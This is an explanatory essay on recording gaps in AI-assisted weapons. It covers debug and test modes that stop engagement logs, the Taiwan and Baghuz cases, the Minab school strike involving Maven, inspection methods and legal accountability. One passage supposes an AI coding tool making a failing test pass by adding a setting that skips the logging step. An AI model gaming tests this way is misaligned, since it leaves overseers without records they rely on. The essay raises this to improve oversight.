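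Debug mode can also make a system overwrite its records in temporary storage. Many systems write first to a fixed block of memory and overwrite the oldest entries when it fills up. The battery's ordinary events take up about 20 MB a day, so a 64 MB block would hold about three days of them. Debug mode writes 2 MB a second, which would fill the same block in 32 seconds. The software would then overwrite the record of a shot about half a minute after it was fired, before anyone had reached the wreckage.

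The recorder can also stop because of a fault while the gun keeps working. If a technician forgets to turn debug mode off in the evening, its 2 MB a second of output fills a 64 GB disk in just under nine hours, and by morning the software has nowhere to write. Programmers often let software keep running when the disk is full so that the whole system does not shut down. This is reasonable for a payroll program, but in the battery it leaves a gun that can still fire while recording nothing, and the console may look normal.

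All four gaps are dangerous only when the gun is loaded and its firing circuit can close, so a technician who loses a week of debug data on an empty gun harms nobody.

### Known accidents, and a case that nobody has documented

The best-documented fatal mode error happened in Taiwan. On 1 July 2016, a navy patrol vessel in harbour at Kaohsiung fired a supersonic anti-ship missile before an exercise. It hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three of his crew. That day, an unnamed defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that an enlistee had switched the system from simulation to combat mode and given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. The Navy said a sergeant had acted with no superior officer present while the missile was in the wrong launch mode, according to Central News Agency's *Soldier fires missile without any supervisors present*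 (2016).

The ministry published its inquiry in late August. According to the Central News Agency (2016) report on it, a petty officer had told subordinates to connect four missiles to the ship's firing system before the exercise, and had set the system to combat mode for two of them. The Navy's chief of staff said a lack of clear instructions had contributed to the incident (Chen, *MND explains cause of missile incident*).

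This mode error was the reverse of the one in the battery example, because a crew preparing for an exercise had a system in live mode. The accounts describe no missing records, but they show that once the missiles were connected, there was little to prevent a rehearsal from becoming a launch. One person could set the mode, and nobody was there to check it.

Repeated searches of public sources have found no documented case in which a debug, test or maintenance mode hid a lethal strike. The danger described here is an inference from how such software works.

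The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. American strikes hit more than 85 targets that night, and the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command had said that machine learning helped identify targets for them. When reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

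*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) describes this case. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, has read hundreds of the American military's assessments of such cases. It found that they cover whether civilians were harmed but not the technology that helped choose the target, so they would not show which mode the software was in. Airwars has not shown that AI was involved in al-Rawi's death, and the command's confusion might come from poor communication between offices. Either way, an organisation that cannot find out whether it used AI in a strike is unlikely to notice that a debug mode was on.

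The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no system for keeping comprehensive records of alleged violations of the law of war, and recommended that it build one.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence if few cases would become public. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20% chance that a debug mode had hidden a lethal strike somewhere, and that such a case would become public one time in ten. Finding no case should lower that 20% to about 18%. If such cases nearly always became public, finding none would lower it almost to zero. An officer deciding how much to spend can reasonably insist on cheap precautions without a known case, but should scrutinize expensive ones more closely.

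### Accident, convenience and concealment

Recording can stop because a part failed, because someone turned it off for convenience, or because someone wanted to hide a shot. An investigator can rarely tell which from the gap in the battery's log alone, and can learn more from the circumstances around it.

| Evidence | Accident | Convenience | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the mode | Nobody; a restart or fault did it | A technician with an open repair job | Someone with no job to do, or using a colleague's login |
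| When recording stopped | At no particular time, perhaps days before the shot | At the start of a job, often at similar hours | Shortly before a planned shot, or just after one |
| What else is missing | Everything that relied on the failed part | Whatever slowed the job down | Records of one shot, perhaps in several systems |
| What people did next | Carried on, unaware | Wrote it in the repair book or told the next shift | Gave reasons that other records contradict |

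The same person can cause a gap in the engagement log by accident and a gap in the mode record to conceal it. A technician may carelessly leave debug mode on, learn the next morning that the gun killed someone, and then delete the entry showing that he turned the mode on. An investigator who looks for a single explanation may wrongly excuse the deletion or wrongly conclude that he left debug mode on deliberately.

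Patterns help when a single event is ambiguous. If debug mode is on for 2% of the time, about half an hour a day, and the gun fires 300 times in a hundred days, about six shots should fall in debug mode by chance. If 18 did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. Concealment would be only one possible explanation. The sensor fault might appear only in heavy raids, so that technicians turn on debug mode just when the gun fires most. Comparing the 18 shots with others fired in equally heavy raids would test that.

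The dispute over an American strike at Baghuz, Syria, on 18 March 2019 shows how hard it is to establish motive when people write the records. The strike killed dozens of people, at least four of them civilians according to the military. An Air Force lawyer, Dean Korsak, believed he might have witnessed war crimes. The Promethean (2021), a university publication retelling The New York Times's reporting, quotes the allegation that a unit deliberately made false entries in its strike log to cover up what it had done. According to Firstpost, the only assessment made immediately after the strike came from the ground unit that had ordered it.

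However, the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), led by General Michael Garrett, found no evidence that anyone had meant to conceal anything. It did find many breaches of reporting policy at several levels of command, which led to long delays. Garrett and a committee of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video, and compared them with statements people had made at the time of the strikes and afterwards. The review agreed with an earlier decision to close the complaint as unsubstantiated. Someone reported possible civilian deaths immediately after the strikes, which supports the review's conclusion because people planning a cover-up would have had reason not to report them.

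But the review's published summary doesn't address the log entries one by one, and it withholds sources and methods, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The reviewer was also a serving general judging the conduct of other officers. The allegation remains unproven, and the review is the most detailed evidence on the question. If a machine had recorded the times of the strikes and of every later change to the log, the two sides would have agreed on which entries someone added or altered, and when, though they could still have disagreed about why.

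### Rules for leaving live mode

The simplest protection is an interlock, a switch that breaks the firing circuit when the crew selects any mode except live. Like the switch for the stop button, it should be in the wiring, not the software. For extra safety in training, the crew can also unload the gun.

Keeping the firing circuit open in these modes makes maintenance harder and can delay the defence of the base. Technicians can't trace faults that appear only when the gun fires, such as those caused by recoil shaking a loose connector. An attack may also begin during a training session. If returning to live mode takes 30 seconds and classification another 8, a drone that starts 2 km away and flies at 40 m/s will be 480 m from the base when the gun is ready. At 100 m/s, the drone would reach the base in 20 seconds, before the system had returned to live mode.

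For jobs that need live rounds, the army can accept a weaker rule that lets the gun fire in debug mode if the mode cannot affect the recorder. This requires the independent recorder described earlier, which is more hardware to buy and maintain. That recorder also can't capture what the classifier was doing, so an investigator would know that the gun fired and whether the operator pressed stop, but might never learn why the software chose the target.

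Returning to live mode should be quick, but this conflicts with the lesson from Taiwan, where the system was in combat mode before the exercise had begun. Changing the mode and arming the gun should therefore be separate steps. One person can restore live mode and its recording with a single control. Closing the firing circuit should take a second control, after the console has removed every simulated target and shown how many live rounds are loaded. If a simulated drone remained from training, the software could aim real rounds at empty sky above the farm.

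Every change of mode should leave an entry somewhere other than the battery's own log, with the time, a name and a reason. The battery should wait for the custodian or the independent recorder to acknowledge the entry before it changes mode, because debug mode may stop the entry from being sent. If the link to the custodian is down, the acknowledgement can come from the independent recorder alone, so that a crew with a broken radio can still repair it. Each entry takes a few hundred bytes, and once it is in a hash chain nobody can remove it unnoticed. People who have to type a reason will write "test" every time, so a short list of choices plus the number of the repair job is more useful to auditors, who can check whether the job existed.

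A second person should approve any change that reduces recording or allows live rounds in another mode. A superior at the console in Kaohsiung might have asked why two missiles were in combat mode. Small crews will find this rule hard to follow, particularly at night when only one operator is awake. The usual solution is to have a duty officer approve changes remotely. Like operators, duty officers can start approving requests out of habit, so auditors should submit a few test requests that ought to be refused.

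Debug mode should also expire by itself, say after 30 minutes, so that nobody can leave it on overnight. Expiry should restore the recording but leave the firing circuit open until someone arms the gun, because a battery that returned to live mode automatically might do so with a technician standing in front of the barrel. A forgotten repair job would therefore leave the base undefended, so an alarm should sound several minutes before expiry and continue until someone responds. Technicians will have to renew debug mode repeatedly during a long fault trace, and they will complain about it.

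Signed software prevents people from getting around these rules by loading unapproved software. The testers sign each approved version, and the gun's start-up hardware refuses to run anything without a valid signature. The manufacturer can then leave the debug code out of the version that goes into service, and sign a separate debug version that runs only while a physical key holds the firing circuit open. A fault in the service version may not appear in the debug version, because the two are different software. Urgent repairs have to wait for a signature, and if the army loses the signing key, it can't update a battery until it has replaced the key in that battery. A signature also proves only who approved the software, so the gun will still run an approved version with a badly designed maintenance mode.

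### Whether a gun with a broken recorder should fire

The most disputed rule would block firing whenever the recorder fails. Its supporters make a strong argument that crews would then repair a broken recorder at once instead of putting it off. Nobody could gain anything by disabling the recorder before a shot, because the gun would not fire. Investigators would never have to determine whether a gap in the recording was an accident.

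Opponents answer that people on the base should not die because a memory card failed. They can add that the rule gives the enemy a new target, since breaking the recorder would disarm the gun. Crews under attack would also find ways around the block, for instance by wiring in a dummy device that reports a healthy recorder. The gun would then fire without a record while the console showed nothing wrong.

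The number of shots lost to the rule depends mainly on how reliable the recorder is. If a recorder fails every 2,000 hours and takes 10 hours to replace, it is out of action about 0.5% of the time. A battery that fires three times a day would then lose five or six shots a year. With two recorders that fail independently, it would lose about one shot in 37 years. In practice, a single power surge or shell fragment can destroy both recorders. If one failure in ten disabled the pair, the battery would lose about one shot every two years, and separate power supplies and locations would lower that further. A second recorder, which costs little compared with the gun, would therefore largely solve the problem that much of the dispute is about.

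Some shots would still be lost, and one of them might have stopped a drone that goes on to hit a barracks. For a gun defending a base, a reasonable compromise is to block firing by default but give the commander an emergency release behind a numbered seal. Breaking the seal lets the gun fire for a limited time, perhaps one hour, and advances a mechanical counter that nobody can turn back. The crew must start a written record, and the commander must report the release as soon as the attack ends. Crews might break the seal every week until the release becomes the normal way to operate, so someone outside the unit should compare the counters of different batteries and order an inspection if, for example, one reads 40 when its neighbours read 1.

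A planned strike on a building rarely has to happen in the next ten seconds, so the block can stay absolute for weapons that attack from a distance, with a second recorded weapon as the fallback. The hardest cases are in between, such as a strike to rescue soldiers under fire, where the argument for the emergency release is as strong as it is at the base but people on the ground are at greater risk from an unrecorded error.

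Whatever the rule, the crew has to know which of its equipment is working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes an American cruiser's attack on its own side's jets in the Red Sea. The ship's data link had performed poorly before the shots, several of its functions for telling friend from enemy had faults, and the people on watch did not clearly understand which of them were working. The problem was with identification, not recorders, but it is a warning about any rule that lets a crew fight with broken parts, because whoever accepts the risk may not know what has failed. The battery's console should show a recorder fault in the same place as the target, so that the operator sees it.

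### Modes that an AI tool may have written

Programmers add debug switches while building software, and AI tools increasingly do some of that building. The Pentagon has asked industry for tools that can generate, test, debug and deploy code with human oversight, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A coding tool told to make a failing test pass may add a setting that skips a slow step. If that step writes the engagement log, the setting gives the battery a new way to stop recording, one that no person designed.

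*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), took effect on 8 September 2026. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and leaves developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. AI-written code and tests must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write, including a check for logical errors and safety implications. Reviewing the tests is useful because a tool that writes both the code and its test can leave the same thing out of both. For example, it might test the log only in live mode.

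Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An automated build process must produce a verifiable history of where the software came from and how the team built it. With that history, an investigator could trace an unexpected debug setting to the version that introduced it, and find out whether an AI tool wrote it and who approved the change.

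The instruction's rules on AI-written code and secure development do not mention debug modes. Its security requirements cover logging, but only out of concern that logs might leak sensitive information, so a developer could comply by recording less. The rules also do not specify whether an engagement log counts as safety-critical. A programmer could argue that it does not, because a gun aims just as safely without one. If that argument were accepted, no person would have to approve an AI tool's changes to the logging code. The officer buying the battery can remove the doubt by listing the recorder, the mode switch and the firing interlock as safety-critical functions in the contract.

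The instruction also exempts software funded as research or as a prototype until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Most debug modes date from that early stage. The rules start to apply when the battery's software enters the programme, but nobody can then reconstruct a list of models that the developers never had to keep. A buyer should therefore ask for those records from the first day of the prototype. The HALO Act's tests of new operating states could also miss a debug mode, as noted earlier.

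Review rules work only if people have time to review. The Department of War's guide *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* cites research on large collections of code, which found that organisations that adopted AI code generation quickly, without matching oversight, had more duplicated code and declining quality over time. This is a correlation, and hurried organisations may write worse code with or without AI.

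The department also appears to have limited capacity for oversight. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in service, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps to teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the answers may predate the September instruction, which requires teams to keep monitoring the performance of AI-enabled systems in operation. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that anyone in the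 programme office will notice a stray debug setting, so an inspector who visits the gun should look for one.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector can check this most directly by staging the same engagement in every mode and comparing the records. She connects a dummy load in place of live rounds, plays a recorded drone into the sensors, and has the operator veto one attack and allow the next. The inspector's own sensor on the firing circuit shows whether the gun would have fired. A badly designed battery might produce these results.

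| Mode | Current in the firing circuit | Entry in the engagement log | What happened to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes | Yes | Complete |
| Training | Yes | No | Filed as an exercise and wiped at the end of the course |
| Maintenance | No | No | Nothing to record |
| Debug | Yes | No | Overwritten after 32 seconds |

A battery fails the test in any mode where current flows but the engagement log has no entry. This battery fails in training and debug modes. It passes in maintenance mode because the gun could not fire.

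Changes between modes need their own tests because a record can disappear during the switch. With four modes there are twelve changes, and an inspector can test each one at all six stages of an engagement, from before detection to effect, for a total of 72 combinations. At 30 seconds each, a test rig can run them all in 36 minutes. According to the earlier table of trials, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 60 runs of each combination without a failure, or 36 hours for all 72.

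These tests cover only the modes that the inspector knows about. A manufacturer may forget a setting that an engineer added years ago, so the inspector should also search the software for anything that changes what the log records. She should allow for software that behaves differently under test, by design or by accident. A rig may press buttons faster than a person, and a dummy load may draw a different current than live rounds do, and either could trigger code that never runs in combat. Unannounced checks on guns in service reduce this risk, as does comparing the fingerprint of their software with that of the version that passed the tests.

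The inspector should also check the logs from past months. If every entry has a number and the log jumps from 8,204 to 8,219, then 14 entries are missing. Numbering does not reveal events that the software never recorded, so the battery should also write a short "still recording" entry every 10 seconds, whatever the mode. If recording stops for 20 minutes, 120 of these entries will be missing, and the inspector can distinguish the failure from a night when nothing happened. Many gaps will have ordinary causes, such as a power cut or an update that reset the counter. She can check each one against the repair book and the custodian's list of mode changes.

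No mode can switch off the ammunition count described earlier. If a unit issued 600 rounds to the battery, 540 remain and the log shows 45 fired, 15 are unexplained. The inspector should first rule out ordinary explanations, such as misfired rounds sent for disposal, rounds lent to a neighbouring gun, test shots, or a miscount. Most of these should have paperwork.

The pattern of the logged shots may then suggest what happened. Suppose the 45 logged rounds consist of two full bursts of 20 and a third that, according to the log, ended after five rounds when the operator pressed stop. The 15 missing rounds would exactly complete the third burst. The recorder may have failed partway through that burst. Or the stop command may have ended the log entry while the gun went on firing, which would mean that the override had failed in a real engagement and nobody knew. The match could also be a coincidence.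 The number of missing rounds is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a reading from the independent recorder could be.

The count can show only that a shot was fired sometime between one count and the next. A weekly count leaves a week to search, and a count at each change of shift leaves eight hours. Counts are most useful just before and just after any session outside live mode, because a difference between them points to that session. Someone from outside the crew should count the rounds and compare the total with the depot's record of what it issued, since a crew could make the numbers agree by adding spare rounds from an unofficial stock. Larger munitions are easier to trace because each one can carry a serial number, and a missing interceptor is hard to explain as a miscount.

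Software that only recommends targets uses no ammunition, so an inspector can instead compare the strikes a headquarters carried out with the recommendations in the software's log. If planners say they used the software for a strike but the log has no matching entry, the gap, like a missing round, may mean the system was used while recording was off.

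## Investigating a strike and deciding who answers for it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) calls the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century. The planners had used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 streams of data for commanders. Maven does not fire weapons, so an investigator has to find out how its advice influenced the decisions people formally made.

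The steps are the same as in the investigation of the farm worker's death. The investigator secures the records, compares them with evidence the army does not control, puts the events in order and works out whether anyone could have stopped the attack. She considers blame last, because people who have already picked a culprit tend to read an ambiguous log as proof of guilt.

### Securing the records

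After the wreckage kills the farm worker, the investigator has to prevent people and programs from changing the evidence. She takes the gun out of service and copies the engagement log, the independent recorder and the software exactly as it was running. She instructs the manufacturer to keep its repair tickets and messages. Because the battery eventually overwrites its temporary storage, the duty officer needs standing permission to start copying before the investigator arrives.

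The investigator should hear the operator's account before showing her the log. Someone who has just read that she pressed the veto at 27.0 seconds may sincerely begin to remember it that way. The operator should then see the log before anyone accuses her, because she may have an explanation for an entry that looks bad, such as nine seconds without input that she spent on the phone with her commander.

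Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, according to unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The investigation began in March on the orders of Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command (Centcom), the command that carried out the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a review of the intelligence.

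After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The repair is sensible, but it changes evidence. If the update replaced the February version and nobody kept a copy, investigators can no longer run the software the planners used. It is unclear from public accounts whether anyone kept one.

### Comparing them with outside evidence

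The investigator of the farm worker's death can compare the battery's log with the survey company's GPS record of the flight, air traffic radar and the position of the wreckage. The log might put the drone in sector 2, which was open to fire, while the GPS record puts it over the farm in sector 4, which was closed. In that case, either a sensor was wrong or someone edited the log afterwards, and the custodian's hashes can usually rule out an edit.

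Almost all the public evidence on the Minab strike comes from outside the Pentagon. The fullest inquiry is by the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published by the activist outlet YAC News, reports that the mission's investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base, and concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base. An investigator should therefore look for the error in the target list, not in the missile's guidance.

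The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says the mission thought the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence to recklessness. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The statements quoted in that article attack the Human Rights Council and do not address the physical evidence.

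The mission and the Pentagon officials also describe the faulty intelligence differently. The mission said that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials said that an old label still marked the school as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Both accounts could be true, but a failure to check a report would need a different remedy from a failure to update a label.

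Outside investigators have been most successful at counting the dead. Early Iranian reports gave 168 deaths, and the county prosecutor later reduced the figure to 156. Airwars (2026) looked for independent evidence of each name on the prosecutor's list and initially found it for 152. By October it had identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the Associated Press drew on these records. Outside investigators can establish who died and what hit them, but the reason for choosing the target is in files they cannot access.

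### Putting the events in order

| When | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings are visible | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst records changes at the site, in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Bloomberg's reporting |
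| Late February 2026 | Planners enter the site into Maven, and it becomes a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February, about 11:00 | Teachers telephone parents to collect their children | A parent |
| About 11:16 | The first missile hits | A teacher who survived |
| Less than a minute later | The second missile hits | The same teacher |

An Iranian newspaper puts the first missile at 11:20, and the earliest social media reports appeared shortly after 11:30. These times are close enough for an investigator to match the strike with American records after converting between time zones. When it was 11:16 in Minab, it was 07:46 in universal time, which armed forces commonly use in their logs, and 02:46 at Centcom's headquarters in Florida.

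The table has a large gap between the planners' list and the first missile. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally reviewed a target before launch. The public record does not show which of them looked at Minab, what they saw, or when they approved it.

### Whether anyone could have stopped it

An investigator works backwards from the impact. The second missile arrived less than a minute after the first, so nobody could have seen the damage, recognised a school and stopped the second missile in time. There may have been more time to intervene while both missiles were in flight. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 km/h, so a launch from 600 km away, which is only a guess, would have given about 41 minutes. Recent versions can receive new orders by satellite, but the public accounts do not establish whether these missiles could.

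A working abort button could not have helped, because only someone who doubted the target would have pressed it, and the information that should have raised that doubt was in another database. The commander's screen presumably still showed the old label, and nothing that happened at the school during those 41 minutes would have reached him. Parents had half an hour or less between the first notice that the school was closing and the strike.

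The better chances to stop the strike came earlier, during planning. Centcom had ten specialists in preventing civilian harm until recent cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left one. None of the Pentagon's remaining specialists reviewed the Minab strike beforehand. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, but they were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake.

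The number of targets helps to explain the shortage. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If a specialist needed half an hour for each, the work would take 500 hours, or about six working days for ten people and three months for one. Planners could have started earlier, but the administration's demand for a rapid, overwhelming attack left them less time. A commander who lacked reviewers could also have struck fewer targets on the first day. The records would also show whether anyone proposed that.

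### What nobody has established about the AI

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be accurate, because software can work as designed and still rank targets using a wrong label. But Palantir has a product to protect, and officials who blame over-reliance on software may be drawing attention away from the people who set the schedule.

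The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, but finds nothing in the reporting that establishes an AI system independently chose the school. Cooper has said that people made the final decision on what to attack, but nobody outside the investigation can check whether that was true for this target.

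| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the software propose the school, or did a person add it? | The first entry for the target, with the account that created it |
| Why did it rank as a target for the first day? | The ranking, the inputs and the software version |
| Did Maven have access to the analyst's remarks of 2019? | The list of connected databases, and a log of what the software retrieved |
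| How old were the pictures that reviewers saw? | Copies of their screens, with the date of each image |
| How long did each reviewer spend on it? | The times at which each person opened and approved the file |
| Did anyone believe that a senior commander was there? | The intelligence report cited in the target file |
| Why did staff expect a warning about stale data? | Training material, the contract and messages to Palantir's support staff |

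If the February version still exists, an investigator could rerun it. She could first load the original data and confirm that the school appears on the list, then add the analyst's remarks. If the school drops off, it was probably listed because the two databases weren't connected. If it stays, the software or its settings gave the remarks too little weight. She could also apply Palantir's new check to the February data. If the check flags the school, the warning signs were already in Maven before the strike, though Palantir could fairly object that nobody had ordered that check at the time.

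By early December 2026 the Pentagon had not published its report on the Iran school strike, though officials had described it months earlier as nearly complete. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times, said Hegseth's advisers had told staff they planned to wait until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

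### Operator, commander, developer and state

It is fair to blame an operator who had the time, the information and a working control but did not use them. The Tomahawk crew had coordinates but probably could not check them. The people who reviewed the target may have been able to open a recent satellite picture, and judging them depends mainly on whether they could.

Commanders choose how fast to strike and how much checking to require. The law of armed conflict obliges them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do this. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a commander can argue that nobody could examine 1,000 targets closely in a day. The counterargument is that he accepted that pace, unless the records show that he objected.

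Developers can design a display that hides the age of its data, or oversell what their product checks. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that staff often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. Some former senior officers now work for Palantir inside Centcom's headquarters. If these former officers knew that staff expected Maven to flag stale data and did not correct them, the case against the company would be stronger, but no public evidence shows that they knew. American courts tend to protect a contractor that built what the government specified and warned officials of known dangers, so the company's support messages would be important evidence for either side.

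States are responsible for what their forces do. A 1907 Hague convention that the United States joined requires a state that breaks the laws of land warfare to pay compensation where the case demands it. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the UN mission asked both Iran and the United States to compensate victims fully. Families have few ways to force payment because American law bars most lawsuits over combat.

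### If no individual is guilty

After Minab, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish its findings, to discipline or prosecute those responsible, and not to base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. The organisation has argued for years that fully autonomous weapons would make such prosecutions nearly impossible. A machine cannot stand trial or form the intention that a crime requires. Commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, but if a machine commits no crime, there may be no crime that its commander failed to prevent. A programmer who meant no harm is unlikely to be prosecuted, especially if she wrote the code ten years earlier.

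Better logs would not remove this difficulty. A perfect record of the battery's engagement might show that the operator had no time, that the commander had followed the manual and that the programmer had made an ordinary mistake. The family would then know what had happened, but there would still be nobody to prosecute.

Others hold that command and state responsibility are enough. They see the battery as a weapon like any other, and think a commander who switches it on beside a farm without closing the sector is as responsible as one who shells the farm without looking. The Minab strike gives them some support, since people compiled the list, approved it and launched the missiles, and the UN mission reached its finding under existing law without any theory about AI. They can reasonably say that the United States has rules and has so far declined to apply them in public.

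Their argument depends on what commanders knew or should have known, and logs affect that directly. If an operator has vetoed shots at the same survey drone six times, a commander whose staff receive those records cannot plausibly claim that the seventh incident was unforeseeable. Because he could make that excuse without the records, a legal test based on knowledge gives him a reason to prefer a weapon that records little, unless the law also treats a failure to keep records as a fault.

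The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes holding states liable for serious harms caused by autonomous weapons without requiring proof that any individual was at fault. She calls these harms "war torts", after torts, the civil wrongs for which people can claim compensation. A victim's family would not have to prove what the operator was thinking, and the state, which chose the weapon and benefits from it, would pay. Because the state also has the evidence, a court could presume that the weapon caused the death unless the state produced a complete log showing otherwise, so losing the log would cost the state money.

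But payment alone may change little. The administration is seeking $1.5 trillion in defence spending, according to The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). If the United States paid $1 million for each of the 157 people whom Airwars identified, the total would be about 0.01% of that. A government might pay without ever asking why the target list was wrong. Liability without fault would also need a rule for cases that involve both human and AI decisions, such as a pilot using AI-selected targets, because a state could otherwise escape liability by pointing to a person who clicked "approve". Crootof's proposal seems best treated as an addition to individual responsibility, with compensation paid early while the search for individual fault continues.

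### The operator who had one second

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warns that people tend to blame a failure on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, but protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead of a driver.

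A detailed log can make this worse. Suppose the battery fires at a survey drone flying at 100 m/s. The log shows the drone's detection at 0.0 seconds, the announcement at 8.0, no input from the operator, and the command to fire at 10.0. A lawyer for the manufacturer could tell a court that the operator could have vetoed the shot and chose not to. But a veto takes about a second to stop the gun, so she had only about 1 second after the announcement to act. The log is accurate but misleading, because the court is unlikely to know how little anyone can do in that time.

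When an operator gives no input before a strike, the log should record how much usable time she had to veto it and how many other targets were on her screen. A court should also compare her with other operators. Suppose trained crews facing planted false targets vetoed 36 of 40 when they had 16 usable seconds, but only 2 of 40 when they had one. If she also had one second, her failure to veto would be almost no evidence of how careful she was, because a careful operator would most likely have failed to veto too.

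An army could make this a rule. If fewer than half of trained operators can veto a planted false target in the time an operator had, nobody may treat her silence as approval or negligence. Under this rule, the army could still punish an operator for sleeping on duty, but it could not properly blame her for the death, since staying awake would probably not have prevented it. Crews could do badly on the tests on purpose to lower the standard, which is one more reason for outsiders to run them.

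The log also covers the operator in far more detail than anyone senior to her. It records each button she presses to a tenth of a second, while the commander may have decided in a conversation to run the battery in supervised mode beside an occupied field. At Minab, Maven's log might identify the junior reviewer who opened the target file for 40 seconds. It probably would not contain the order to hit so many targets in one day, or the decision to cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Those decisions need records with names and dates, and investigators should request those records along with the software's log.

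### Who keeps the log and who reads it

A unit should not have sole control of the evidence about itself, and a complete copy in one distant office is also vulnerable. The arrangement below divides the work for the battery.

| Who | What they keep | What they may read |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A working copy that it cannot delete | Its own engagements |
| Inspector general | The complete archive | Everything |
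| Legislature | The hashes, through its auditors | Findings automatically; full records in closed session |
| Manufacturer | Nothing from weapons in service | Technical entries about a stated fault |
| Outside investigators | A sealed copy of the case they are investigating | Everything about that engagement, with a security clearance |
| Victims and families | A copy of the findings | Entries about the harm, with tactical details removed |

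The unit needs its log to fix faults and brief the next shift. The inspector general, an internal watchdog outside the field commanders' authority, is the natural owner of the archive because the office already handles secrets. But the office is not fully independent, since President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025 and a successor could fear dismissal too. The legislature's auditors should hold the archive's hashes so that nobody in the executive branch can alter it undetected.

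A manufacturer needs technical data to repair its product. The inspector general should give it the data it needs for a named fault and keep a record of each request. The contract should also require documentation good enough for an outside engineer to interpret the log, so that the manufacturer is not the only party able to do so.

Legislators can already demand a great deal, but to get it they need deadlines that the Pentagon cannot extend. The House committee's version of the defence bill would require the final report on Minab within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times, and the Senate's draft would also try to compel its release. Because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, it could comply with the House wording without ever finishing. The deadline should instead run from the date of the strike. A limit of 180 days would have fallen on 27 August,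 more than two months before the elections. Representative Adam Smith, who is expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee from January, has promised oversight of the war, but the families' access to the truth should not depend on election results.

The armed forces are also poorly placed to be the only investigators. In a separate case, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded there, asked for an outside inquiry and told the Associated Press that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working". He is a complainant, so his opinion needs the same caution as the Army's. But a military inquiry that cleared everyone would persuade more people if an outsider had also read the log.

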